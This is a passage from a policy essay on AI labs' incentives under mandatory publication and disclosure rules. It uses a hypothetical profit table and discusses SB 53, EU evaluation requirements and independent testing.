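The strongest objection to stricter rules is that a company forced to publish will do less research, or give it to teams that never write papers. Arora and colleagues found that American manufacturers published less science when rivals used it, which makes the worry about less research credible. The length of the permitted delay affects a company's incentive to do research, as the earlier example of a lab with a cheaper training method shows. The research costs the lab $10 million and saves it $15 million. The three-month figures below are newly made up, and the others come from that example.

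| When the lab publishes | Gain from publishing | Profit lost to rivals | Overall profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | $4 million | $12 million | −$3 million |
| After three months | $3.75 million | $7 million | $1.75 million |
| After six months | $3.5 million | $3 million | $5.5 million |
| Never | None | None | $5 million |

As before, the lab would drop the project if it had to publish at once. A three-month cap on delay would leave the lab $3.25 million worse off than secrecy, but the project would still pay for itself. A similar project that would earn only $2 million in secret would lose $1.25 million under that cap, so the lab would drop it. A six-month cap would cost the lab nothing here, because by then it would prefer to publish anyway.

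The cap also starts only when somebody finishes a draft, so the lab can save its $3.25 million by telling the team not to write one. Or it could move the work to engineers whose job has never included publishing, and a regulator couldn't easily tell which of their notes should have been papers. So for training methods, a compulsory cap would probably produce fewer papers than its supporters hoped, and perhaps less research. A voluntary cap may still make sense for a lab that wants to hire people who care about publishing.

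Rules about flaws and unflattering test results work better. A rival gains much less from learning that a chatbot leaks private data than from learning a training method, so disclosing the leak hurts the lab mostly because customers find out. Lawmakers can also tie the duty to disclose to a product's release instead of a paper's publication. SB 53 does this for catastrophic risks by requiring a lab to publish a summary when it releases a model, whichever team ran the tests. If the requirement covered more harms, labs would gain less by reassigning researchers to avoid disclosure.

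A company could still avoid unfavourable results by not running the tests that might produce them, so a duty to publish results needs a duty to test. The EU requires evaluation of the most advanced models, while California requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, which leaves them considerable freedom to choose easy tests. Independent testing would help, and so would a safe harbour for outside researchers, who can study what the lab chose not to and publish the results.

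The objection mostly doesn't apply to written reasons, deadlines for reviewers and appeals, because none of them forces a lab to reveal a secret. Yearly counts of refused drafts also reveal very little, though a lab could lower its count by discouraging drafts. Authors could also have the right to reject changes to their conclusions. A lab could still cut a trade secret or refuse the paper, but its lawyers could not change "dangers" to "risks" if the authors objected. Some papers would then go unpublished because the company would rather refuse them than accept the authors' wording, but those that were published would at least reflect what their authors believed.
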